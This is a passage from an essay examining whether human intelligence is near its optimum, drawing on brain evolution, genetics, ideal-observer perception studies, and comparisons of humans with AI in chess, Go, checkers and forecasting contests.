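Other trade-offs are between abilities. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man whose memory seemed to have no limits but who had trouble remembering faces, because he noticed every change of expression.

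Such trade-offs may explain why human attention and memory did not evolve further, but they are weaker evidence about machines. The forager's best choice depends on the bushes and the length of the walk, and a machine may face a different task. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, adds that a machine could switch abilities on and off to suit the task, which people can do only to a small extent.

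The same essay objects that people who do well at one kind of mental task usually do well at others. This doesn't rule out trade-offs. Rich people tend to have both bigger houses and better cars than poor people, even though everyone has to divide their money between the two. Similarly, a healthier brain could do better at everything and still have to give up some of one ability to gain more of another.

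### Has the human brain stopped growing?

Human brain size has levelled off, as we would expect if the disadvantages of a larger brain had grown to match its benefits. *From fossils to mind* gives an average volume of about 600 cubic centimetres for *Homo habilis*, an early member of the human genus, and 1,350 for people today. But nearly all of that growth happened before our species appeared, and researchers disagree about whether brains have shrunk since.

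In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated a decrease in human brain size to the last few thousand years. They suggested that people who could rely on the knowledge of a large society didn't need such large brains. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that 578 of the 987 specimens came from the last 100 years and only 23 from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they used an average for each century instead of individual skulls, the decrease disappeared.

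DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this averaging had hidden the change. In their revised data, *Homo sapiens* skulls from before 11,700 years ago average 1,458 cubic centimetres and recent ones about 1,304. They also list 19 studies that reported decreases, by 8.5% on average. The skull comparison makes some shrinkage plausible, although it relies on only 136 older skulls and when it happened remains uncertain.

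Both teams find no growth in brain volume in the last 300,000 years, which fits a balance between costs and benefits. But volume is a poor guide to how well people think. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a larger average volume for a group of Neanderthals (1,567 millilitres) than for early modern Europeans (1,499 millilitres), and reports that human brains became smaller after people began to think in symbols.

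Brain size is only loosely related to IQ in living people too. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, which means that differences in brain volume account for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Other ways of analysing the data gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a correlation of 0.276 from a single UK Biobank sample of 18,426 people.

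The correlation between brain size and IQ is 0.24, so people whose brains are one standard deviation (about 145 cubic centimetres) larger than average score only 3.6 IQ points higher on average. Men also have larger brains than women, with little or no difference in average intelligence. The organisation of the brain must therefore matter a great deal, and it could have kept improving after brain size stopped increasing, though we can't tell from skulls whether it did.

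### What natural selection optimises

Even if natural selection had balanced every cost and benefit perfectly, people would not be as intelligent as possible. Let B(x) be the reproductive benefit of intelligence level x, and C(x) its cost. Selection favours greater intelligence as long as the next small increase brings more benefit than cost. It stops where the two are equal:

B′(x) = C′(x).

At the level of intelligence that is best for reproduction, the benefits of a small further increase equal its drawbacks, so if it has any drawbacks, it must also have benefits. Greater intelligence is still possible and useful, but no longer worth the extra food, the dangerous births or the longer childhood. This level would be close to the maximum for intelligence only if the drawbacks rose very steeply just above the human level. The space and energy needed for wiring may rise that steeply in a brain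 made of neurons, but a machine has different constraints.

The difference in power between brains and data centres is especially large. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's consumption at about 20 watts. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Even if chips use far more energy than neurons for the same work, the best design for 20 watts is not necessarily the best for 100 megawatts.

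Natural selection also favoured different abilities from the ones people value now. Bostrom and Sandberg note that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count no higher than five or ten, and that people who had to notice predators may have evolved to be too distractible for long abstract work. According to the reply to Kelly and Hoel, being likeable can also be more useful to a social animal than being right.

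Evolution has also had little time to adapt people to modern demands. If a genetic variant gives its carriers an advantage s, the ratio of that variant to its alternatives in the population grows by a factor of about 1 + s each generation. The variant therefore takes about 9.2 / s generations to rise in frequency from 0.01% to 50%. Bostrom and Sandberg's examples are 9,200 generations (230,000 years) for an advantage of 0.1% and 92 generations (2,300 years) for an advantage of 10%. A variant that helps only people with two copies takes far longer, because at first almost nobody has two.

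People have been writing for about 5,500 years, or 220 generations. A genetic variant with a frequency of 0.01% when writing began could have reached 50% only if its selective advantage was more than 4%, and most selection in nature is much weaker than that. Older abilities, such as vision and movement, have had hundreds of millions of years to improve. If people are near an optimum in anything, it is more likely to be in these abilities than in mathematics.

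Evolution also had no way to make silicon chips. But Bostrom and Sandberg warn that showing evolution lacked one means isn't enough, because it might have achieved the same effect by another. Evolution had no other way to achieve the speed of electronics, since no neuron can carry signals that fast. Sample efficiency is harder to explain this way, because learning more from fewer examples might require only different connections among ordinary neurons, and it would have been useful to almost any animal. Evolution could still have missed such an arrangement if the steps towards it were harmful, or if it required too many resources. Even so, the challenge supports Chollet's claim about sample efficiency better than it supports any limit on total ability.

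### Unused genetic variation

Genetic differences between people have a large effect on intelligence. Twin and family studies attribute roughly half of the differences in adults' intelligence test scores to genes, at least in the societies studied. If evolution had already made every improvement within reach, genetic differences should have little effect.

Most of the genetic variants linked to intelligence have tiny effects. Savage and colleagues compared the genomes of 269,867 people in 2018 and found 205 regions associated with test scores. Yet a combined score for common variants predicted only about 5% of the differences in test scores among other people. Howe and colleagues reported in 2022 that these associations are weaker when researchers compare siblings, so some of them probably reflect family circumstances.

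A simplified example shows how much variation could be left unused. Suppose that 10,000 sites in the genome affect intelligence. Each site has a favourable and an unfavourable version, both equally common, and every favourable copy adds the same amount. A person inherits two copies of each site, so the number of favourable copies is like the number of heads in 20,000 coin flips. The average is 10,000, and the standard deviation is

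√(20,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 70.7.

A genome with all 20,000 favourable copies would therefore lie

(20,000 − 10,000) / 70.7 ≈ 141

standard deviations above the mean. This counts only the genetic part of the differences between people. If genes account for half the variance in test scores, the distance is about 100 standard deviations of the scores themselves, or 1,500 IQ points on paper.

Even the most gifted people have used very little of this variation. Someone six standard deviations above the genetic mean, about one person in a billion, has 10,424 favourable copies, or 52% of the total. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. If selection had already raised every favourable version to a frequency of 90%, the top would be 47 standard deviations above the mean instead of 141, still far beyond any living person.

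The IQ figure cannot be taken literally, because the variants' effects must stop adding up long before that score. In the example, nearly everyone has between 48% and 52% of the favourable copies, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over such a narrow range. Far outside that range, the variants would limit one another's effects. If hundreds of them work by producing more neurons, for example, together they would reach the limits on energy, wiring and birth. An IQ of 1,600 also has no clear meaning, because IQ describes how people rank against one another.

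Breeding can still move a trait far beyond its original range. In a 2014 study, Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 strain and a 2005 commercial strain on the same feed. At 56 days, the older strain weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2 kilograms. However, fast-growing chickens are also prone to leg and heart problems. Nobody knows whether intelligence could change as much as body weight.

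The optimality challenge is to explain why selection left so much genetic variation in intelligence. In the example, each favourable copy adds only about 0.15 IQ points, too little for selection to act on strongly. Some variants that raise test scores may also do harm elsewhere in the body. And if people with intermediate intelligence had the most children, selection would have kept the average there, whichever variants produced it.

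Harmful mutations also make it unlikely that any living person has a flawless copy of the human brain's design, even if that design is the best possible. Every child is born with several dozen new mutations, most of them harmless, and selection takes many generations to remove those that do slight damage. If each copy of a gene has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking per birth, and each broken copy reduces reproduction by 0.1%, the broken version settles at a frequency of about 1%. If 5,000 such genes affect the brain, a typical person has about 100 broken copies, and practically everyone has some. Chen and colleagues found examples in 2023, linking rare damaging variants in eight genes to lower cognitive function in adults.

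Ancient DNA suggests that selection was still changing average intelligence recently. In the example, raising the frequency of every favourable version from just 50% to 50.35% would shift the mean by a full standard deviation. Because such small changes can add up, researchers combine many variants to look for a trend. Akbari, Reich and colleagues did this in a 2024 preprint, using DNA from 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years. They found selection for combinations of variants that are now associated with higher intelligence-test scores and more years of schooling. They caution that these traits are measured in modern industrial societies, so it is unclear what made the variants useful in the past.

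More recently, selection may have reversed. Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that Icelanders with more genetic variants associated with longer education had fewer children, and that the average genetic score fell among people born between 1910 and 1990. If both findings hold, the average changed with circumstances and had not settled at an upper limit.

Earlier claims about single genes are less reliable. Bostrom and Sandberg cite evidence of recent selection on two genes involved in brain growth, *microcephalin* and *ASPM*. But Mekel-Bobrov and colleagues, who had worked on the original discovery, found in 2007 that the versions favoured by selection were not associated with higher intelligence.

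The genetic evidence therefore counts against the idea that the average person is near the best that human biology allows. It is weaker evidence against Chollet, who conceded that even smart individuals are not quite at the bound. The evidence also concerns test scores, which are at best an indirect measure of sample efficiency.

### Efficient hardware and optimal thinking

Jacob Cannell made a different argument for an optimum in "Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know", a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that the brain is close to the physical limits for a conventional computer of its size and power consumption.

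The brain at first appears to be far from the physical limits on energy efficiency. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^(−21) joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. If the brain's 20 watts support 10^14 signals a second across synapses, the junctions between neurons, each signal uses 2 × 10^(−13) joules, nearly 70 million times the minimum for erasing a bit.

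Cannell thinks this comparison is misleading. A reliable computer has to use well over the minimum energy on each bit to keep heat from flipping bits at random. A signal across a synapse also does the work of many single-bit operations. And much of the brain's energy goes to moving information around. This last point is well supported. Fox estimates that communication uses 80% of the cortex's energy, and computers have the same problem. In an example from *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

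Critics also objected to Cannell's argument about the energy needed to move information. In "The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation" (2023), a LessWrong contributor called DaemonicSigil pointed out that Landauer's limit applies to erasing a bit and that there is no such minimum for moving one. Light in a glass fibre, for instance, can travel a long way with little loss. This weakens Cannell's argument as a claim about physics in general. The argument may still hold for ordinary wires packed as tightly as axons, since optical parts are bulky and superconducting ones need cooling, although bulk and cooling are less of a problem in a data centre than in a skull.

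Cannell used his estimate mainly to argue against Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI could improve itself enormously in a short time on the same hardware. This argument is narrower than the near-optimality hypothesis, because a machine that only matched the brain's efficiency could still exceed its ability by using more power.

Efficient hardware can also run an inefficient method. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method takes about 20 million. If each comparison uses the same energy, the good method needs 1/25,000 as much. Likewise, the energy the brain uses for each signal doesn't measure how much a person learns from each example. Human brains are no larger than they were 300,000 years ago, yet people now solve problems in calculus and statistics that nobody then could have stated.

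## How close people come to the best possible answer in laboratory tasks

Biology gives only indirect evidence about how good human thinking is. For some laboratory tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible answer from the information available and compare people's answers with it directly. They call an imaginary participant who always gives the best answer an ideal observer. If the near-optimality hypothesis is right, able people should perform nearly as well as the ideal observer.

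### Combining sight and touch

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Ernst and Banks (2002) asked people to judge the height of a virtual ridge by looking at it, feeling it, or both. The ridge was about 55 millimetres high. Participants saw it through stereo glasses and felt it through two devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger.

Each sense gives an estimate with random errors. Let σ_V² be the variance (the average squared error) of sight, and σ_H² the variance of touch. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two, in which each sense counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. The variance of the combined estimate is

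σ_VH² = (σ_V² × σ_H²) / (σ_V² + σ_H²).

If sight has a variance of 4 and touch a variance of 16, the best estimate gives sight a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. When the ridge looks 56 millimetres high and feels 51, that estimate is 55. The combined variance is 64 / 20 = 3.2, so the typical error falls from 2 millimetres with sight alone to 1.8. If both senses have a variance of 4, it falls to 1.4.

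Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. Participants could reliably detect a height difference of about 4.7 millimetres by touch and about 2.2 millimetres by sight, but the figure for sight rose to 11 as the researchers added visual noise. An ideal observer with these thresholds would give sight a weight of about 0.82 when the picture was clear and 0.15 when it was noisiest.

Participants then looked at and felt each ridge at the same time, while the researchers made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres. Their judgements showed how much each participant relied on each sense. This reliance shifted much as the formula predicted, even though the noise level changed at random from one trial to the next and participants had only a second with each ridge. They also detected height differences between ridges about as small as the formula allowed.

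The ideal observer in the experiment makes the best use of two noisy estimates, but it is still limited by the noise in human sight and touch. Anyone with a ruler could do much better, so there is plenty of room for improvement on the task even if people combine their senses perfectly.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (Allen and Goldreich, 2026) reports that people optimally combine cues within touch alone. Participants judged the size of a disk from the distance between two fingers and from how its edge dented the skin. In *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects* (Kirsch and Kunde, 2019), participants enclosed objects on a screen with cursors that they moved by hand. The results followed the expected pattern, but the sizes of the effects differed systematically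 from the predictions.

Current AI does less well on a similar test. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave vision-language models pictures and text that disagreed. The models gave more weight to the more reliable source, but adjusted that weight only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would.

### Where perception falls short

*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (2018), a review by Rahnev and Denison, is the main challenge to the idea that human perception is optimal. They sort the ways people fall short of optimal performance into eight classes. For example, people set the wrong threshold for saying they saw something, balance speed and accuracy poorly, and are more or less confident than they should be.

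*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* lists further examples of people falling short of the best possible performance. Many studies of how people combine information from different senses found that they gave one sense too much weight. In a visual search with unequal rewards, participants failed to look where they would earn the most. Both humans and monkeys performed below the optimum in a fairly simple image-sorting task.

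Such results can come from using the wrong method or from using the right method imprecisely. A shopper who forgets the sales tax every time is doing the first, and one who occasionally makes a mistake adding up the prices is doing the second. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that the earlier studies it lists could not distinguish these causes. The distinction matters for the hypothesis because, if the cause is imprecision, a machine could do better by reasoning exactly as people do but with fewer slips.

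People may also do worse when they have more options. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four experiments in which participants lost most of the sensory information before making a decision. A doctor who remembers only the most likely of five diagnoses has a similar problem if that diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

Rahnev and Denison conclude that researchers should stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and build detailed models of how people decide. That is sensible advice for psychologists, but the near-optimality hypothesis still depends on how far people fall short. Losing a few per cent of accuracy would be consistent with Chollet's comparison of human intelligence to a nearly round ball, but losing most of the available information would not.

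### Routes, plans and probabilities

People are good at finding short round trips through points on a flat map, as Chollet noted. Experiments by MacGregor and Ormerod in 1996 and by Dry and colleagues in 2006 suggest that people's routes are about 1% longer than the shortest possible route with 10 to 20 points, and about 11% longer with 120. The shortest route never crosses itself and visits the outermost points in order. People can quickly see both features on a map but not in a table of distances, so the result is better evidence about human vision than about planning in general.

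People make clearer errors in other kinds of planning. In 2012 Quentin Huys and colleagues had participants plan several moves through a small network in which each move won or lost money. Participants tended to stop considering a plan once it led to a large loss, even when a bigger gain would have followed. This saves effort but sometimes makes people miss the best plan.

The best-known errors are in judging probability. Suppose a personality sketch fits 80% of engineers and 20% of lawyers. In a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, it fits 24 engineers and 14 lawyers, so a person who matches it has a 63% chance of being an engineer. If the group has 70 engineers and 30 lawyers instead, the chance is 90%. Participants in a 1973 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave almost the same answer for two groups like these.

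People find such problems hard partly because of how researchers pose them. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that the share of correct answers rose from about one in six to nearly half when they gave people counts, such as "24 out of 38", instead of percentages. The two versions contain the same information, so an ideal reasoner would do equally well on both.

*Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* proposes that people fail to allow for noise in their own reasoning, which would explain why they seem nearly optimal in perception but not in cognitive inference. If so, they could do better by trusting their conclusions less, even without new information.

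### How many things people can relate at once

Limits on working memory are easier to measure. Xie and Alanwar note that the traditional limit of about seven items is measured in chunks. A chunk is anything a person already knows as a unit, so the digits 1-9-4-5 are four chunks to a small child and one to a historian. Later research often puts the limit closer to four when people cannot group the items.

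Towell's argument about notebooks, though, concerned relating items, which is a different problem from storing them. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested people's ability to relate items in 2005 by asking them to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but only if the cakes are chocolate and have no icing. Accuracy fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five variables participants did no better than chance. They had the graphs to work from, so forgetting the numbers cannot explain the result.

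These are among the clearest findings against the hypothesis. A computer can easily check interactions among five variables, and many practical problems involve more than five. A person who learns a step-by-step method can get further, as with long multiplication.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, equivalent to choosing among about 1,000 equally likely options each second.

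Their main example is a fast typist who produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, a difference counts only if it changes the outcome. Pressing a key harder produces the same letter, so the difference in force doesn't count.

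Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rates, because people also take in information slowly when they memorise it. In blindfold contests, a player studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record-holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards managed 17.7 bits a second, and one who memorised binary digits managed 4.9. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

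Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the usual range for cognition as about 5 to 20 bits a second. But Zheng and Meister's table also includes 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The figure of about 10 bits a second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a fixed limit.

A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of the body. According to Xie and Alanwar, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued in a published comment that movement accounts for most of the information people process. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument behind the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

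Even for conscious tasks, the rate is a poor measure of the quality of thought. A mathematician who spends a week deciding whether a proof is valid and correctly answers "yes" has produced one bit. A higher rate would not by itself improve the mathematician's judgement, though Zheng and Meister expect machines to excel at every human task because their computing power keeps doubling. The hypothesis allows machines a large speed advantage, and the estimate is good evidence that they can have one. The hypothesis also allows a collective advantage, which the estimate suggests for machines that can follow thousands of trains of thought at a time, because people seem able to follow only one.

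The estimate also complicates the claim that people learn from very little data. At 10 bits a second, day and night, a person would take in less than 4 gigabytes in 100 years. Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has received about a million gigabytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. People learn from far less data than AI does by the first figure, but from more by the second. Chollet's formula counts only information that is relevant and new to the learner, which neither figure measures.

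### Making the best of limited resources

Some psychologists think that many apparent errors are sensible ways to save time and effort. Summerfield and Li (2018), in a reply to Rahnev and Denison, argue that distortions in perception help the brain to code information and compute efficiently. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths developed a general version of this idea, which they call resource rationality. From all the methods a mind is able to run, it should choose the one with the highest value of

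expected benefit of the result − cost of the computation.

Suppose a careful method gives a result worth 100 points, minus 30 for the time and effort it takes, and a quick method gives a result worth 90, minus 5. A person nets 70 with the careful method and 85 with the quick one, so the person should use the quick one. A machine that loses only a tenth as many points for time and effort nets 97 with the careful method and 89.5 with the quick one, so it should use the careful one. Both make the best choice by the same standard, but the machine gets the better result.

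Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, applies the idea to people's habit of overestimating the chance of shark attacks and plane crashes. He suggests that people judge a risky action by imagining a few possible outcomes. If they imagined each outcome only as often as it really occurs, they would usually miss rare disasters. In Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, someone who imagined ten pulls would still miss the fatal outcome about one time in six. Griffiths estimates that they would have to imagine around 50 pulls to be nearly certain of including it, which is a lot of thought for an easy decision.

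The more efficient method is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much it matters. Suppose one swim in 1,000 ends in an accident that is 500 times as bad as an ordinary swim is good. The accident gets a weight of 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 and the ordinary swim gets about 1, so a third of the outcomes the swimmer imagines will be accidents. This greatly exaggerates the risk, but it makes quick decisions more reliable.

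The swimmer has used limited time well but still badly misjudges the odds. A system that could consider every outcome would make the right decision without misjudging them. Resource rationality therefore supports only the weaker claim that people are near the best attainable for a mind with their speed and memory. It can even count against Chollet's version of the hypothesis, because people who save effort by ignoring some of the evidence score lower on his ratio.

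Critics object that optimality models are too flexible, because a researcher who can freely choose how much time and effort count against a method can make almost any mistake look sensible. A stronger test is to change how much they count, for example by giving people more time, and see whether people switch methods as predicted. Griffiths also accepts that resource limits do not explain every bad decision. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked about people who eat too much sugar although they know it is bad for them, Griffiths replied that he was not claiming to explain all such cases.

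Axelrod also suggested that teaching someone calculus changes their resources, and Griffiths agreed that it changes which computations they can perform. So education can raise the best performance a human brain can attain.

### Small tasks and general intelligence

Researchers can compare people with an ideal observer only on problems small and well defined enough that they can calculate the ideal answer. Nobody can calculate the best possible theory of a new disease or the best plan for a company from the evidence available. People might be much further from the optimum on such problems than on laboratory tasks such as judging ridges, and these experiments cannot measure how far.

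Optimal performance on a single task does not require much intelligence. In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, and the host opens one of the other two to show that it has no prize. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, so the player should always switch. In 2010 Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder reported that pigeons given many trials of a similar game learned to switch almost every time, while students still chose the worse option on many trials after long practice.

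## How far AI has gone past the best people

Contests between people and machines involve much larger problems than the laboratory tasks. If a machine beats the best people by a wide margin, there was at least that much room for improvement above them. A tie is harder to interpret, because both may have reached a limit, or the machine may just be passing the human level that year. If people are near an optimum, machines should stall soon after overtaking them.

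### The human range

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* looks at how widely people differ in ability and how long machines took to get from the bottom of that range to the top. Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800. In Go, programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range. A checkers program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but it took about another forty years for programs to become world-class.

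The range is wide in other fields too. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. If the best entrant was close to the optimum, most of the others were far from it. So the near-optimality hypothesis can apply only to the best people in each field, and the contests that test it have to include them.

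The range of human intelligence doesn't show how much room there is above it. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects the argument that because human brains share nearly the same design, small design changes make a large difference and a machine would quickly pass from average to far beyond genius. Grace compares the variation among people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move. Fixing a car's broken fuel tank takes an afternoon, but designing the car took two centuries. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation among people, the cleverest people may simply have the fewest, and their lead over everyone else is weak evidence of what a better design could do.

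### Chess and Go

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating so far, 2882, in 2014. The best programs have ratings of around 3,600 on lists of games between computers. A gap of 700 points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.75)), or about 98%. In 100 games the human champion could expect three or four draws and no wins. The two lists have no players in common, so the size of the gap is only approximate.

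Chess programs kept improving after they reached the human level. Their ratings rose from 1,300 to 2,800 in forty years, or about 38 points a year. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If the best programs were then at about 2,800, they have gained roughly 28 points a year in the 29 years since.

A rating gap in chess does not measure the distance to perfect play. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, points out that if people were 99% of the way there and programs 99.9%, the programs might still win every time. The essay uses handicaps instead. When programs first beat champions, people could regain the lead if the program started a pawn down. By the essay's figures, programs can now give up 2.4 pawns, and that lead grew only a little more slowly toward the end than at the start. Versions of Leela Chess Zero have beaten grandmasters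 after starting without a knight, worth about three pawns, but mostly in fast games, where people make more mistakes.

In Go, the weaker player can get a head start of extra stones. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 on equal terms in 2016, and by January 2018 Tencent's Fine Art could give two stones to Ke Jie, one of the best players, and win. Professionals traditionally guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. If they were right, human play was some way from optimal, and programs have already closed much of the gap.

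Even so, Go programs are far from perfect. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program. He used a strategy that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for weaknesses.

### Solved games

Once computers have solved a game, researchers can check how good its champions were. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost fewer than ten games in over forty years. In 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Tinsley's results were close to the best attainable, and even a perfect opponent would have struggled to do much more than draw with him.

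Computers have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen can usually win. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win it against a computer that defended perfectly. He could have won in 31 moves, but he failed to do it within the 50 that the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again from another position that was also a win in 31, and won on the 50th move. Practice helped Browne win, as the hypothesis predicts, but he still took 19 moves more than necessary. Some seven-piece endings take more than 500 moves to win, and even grandmasters cannot explain most of the moves.

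People fall further short of perfect play in deeper games. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, one man played checkers almost perfectly, and nobody comes close to perfect play in the hardest chess endings.

### Do games say anything about open-ended thought?

Board games suit machines unusually well. The rules never change, all the information is on the board, and a program can play millions of practice games and learn the result of each immediately. Some readers of a draft of the Astral Codex Ten essay raised this objection. The essay replied that suitability affects how easily engineers can build a better player, not how far people are from perfect play. That is correct for chess, but it doesn't follow that people are equally far from the optimum in diplomacy or medicine.

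Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to discount chess in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They attribute the machines' lead to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas of life. Speed is only part of the explanation. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network to choose a move from the current position without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level even though Lichess ratings run higher than official ones. The network had learned from millions of positions already analysed by a conventional program, so its training relied on that program's speed. But once trained, its immediate judgement of a chess position was better than almost any person's. Human intuition, one of the abilities that Noah Smith suggested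 might be near its maximum, is well below the maximum in chess.

### How much of the future is predictable?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, and make a similar prediction about persuasion. They think people are already close to the limit in both areas.

Their reason is irreducible error, which the Brier score makes easy to see. A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of

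0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% will average a Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better, and one who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and still average 0.21. Someone who is ten points off can therefore improve by only 0.01, and no amount of intelligence will lower the average further.

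But that limit holds only for a particular body of evidence. Suppose a better researcher can divide such events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance of happening and the other with a 45% chance. The researcher's average score then falls to 0.1475. Forecasters who cannot tell the groups apart will still average 0.21, and because their forecasts are well calibrated, they will see no sign that they could do better. Even if all the best human forecasters get similar scores, that doesn't prove they have reached the limit.

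An Astral Codex Ten essay describes a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and box-office revenue. Reeves takes this as a sign that little room remains for better forecasts. The essay objects that sports leagues match teams evenly to keep results uncertain. In the sports data, the markets beat always guessing 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, where questions are mostly geopolitical, beat it by 0.13.

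The essay also makes three rough estimates of the best possible forecaster, one of which borrows the three-pawn gap from chess. Suppose skilled traders give a 50% chance to an event that then happens. The ideal forecaster would have given it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the estimate. These numbers are little better than guesses, but they show that a large lead in skill could look small on any single question.

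### AI against professional forecasters

Metaculus has run the most direct tests. It asks its Pros, a group of forecasters with excellent records, to answer some of the same questions as AI forecasting bots before anyone knows the outcomes, then compares a team of Pros with a team of the best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

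*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bots' scores since the contests began: −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still took the top four places that summer and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

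The bots caught up sooner than some expected. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus analyses up to May of that year, projected that bots using a single prompt would overtake Pros around June 2027. It questioned earlier claims of parity because they mostly relied on questions whose answers were already known, and traces of those answers can leak into what a model finds when it searches the web.

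Other 2026 results support the same conclusion. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI beat hundreds of entrants to win the summer Metaculus Cup, and that other AIs came second and fifth. A single developer built the winner in under 150 hours. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest covered only about four months.

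ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It acknowledged that the human forecasts dated from 2024.

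Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was also specifically about teams.

Good Judgment raised a second problem. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current market price on many questions, so a system could do well by staying close to it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably did better after allowing for the number of entries. An AI system from the company Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest to beating the price, with almost the same margin. Both may have been near the limit of what anyone can predict,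 or they may have started from the same price and adjusted it slightly.

The Metaculus results have a similar weakness. Pros use AI models in their own research, so a tie between them and the bots does not show how good people are without AI. It is also too early to say that the bots have stalled. They gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by summer. That could be a plateau or just one ordinary season, and the next few seasons should help show which.

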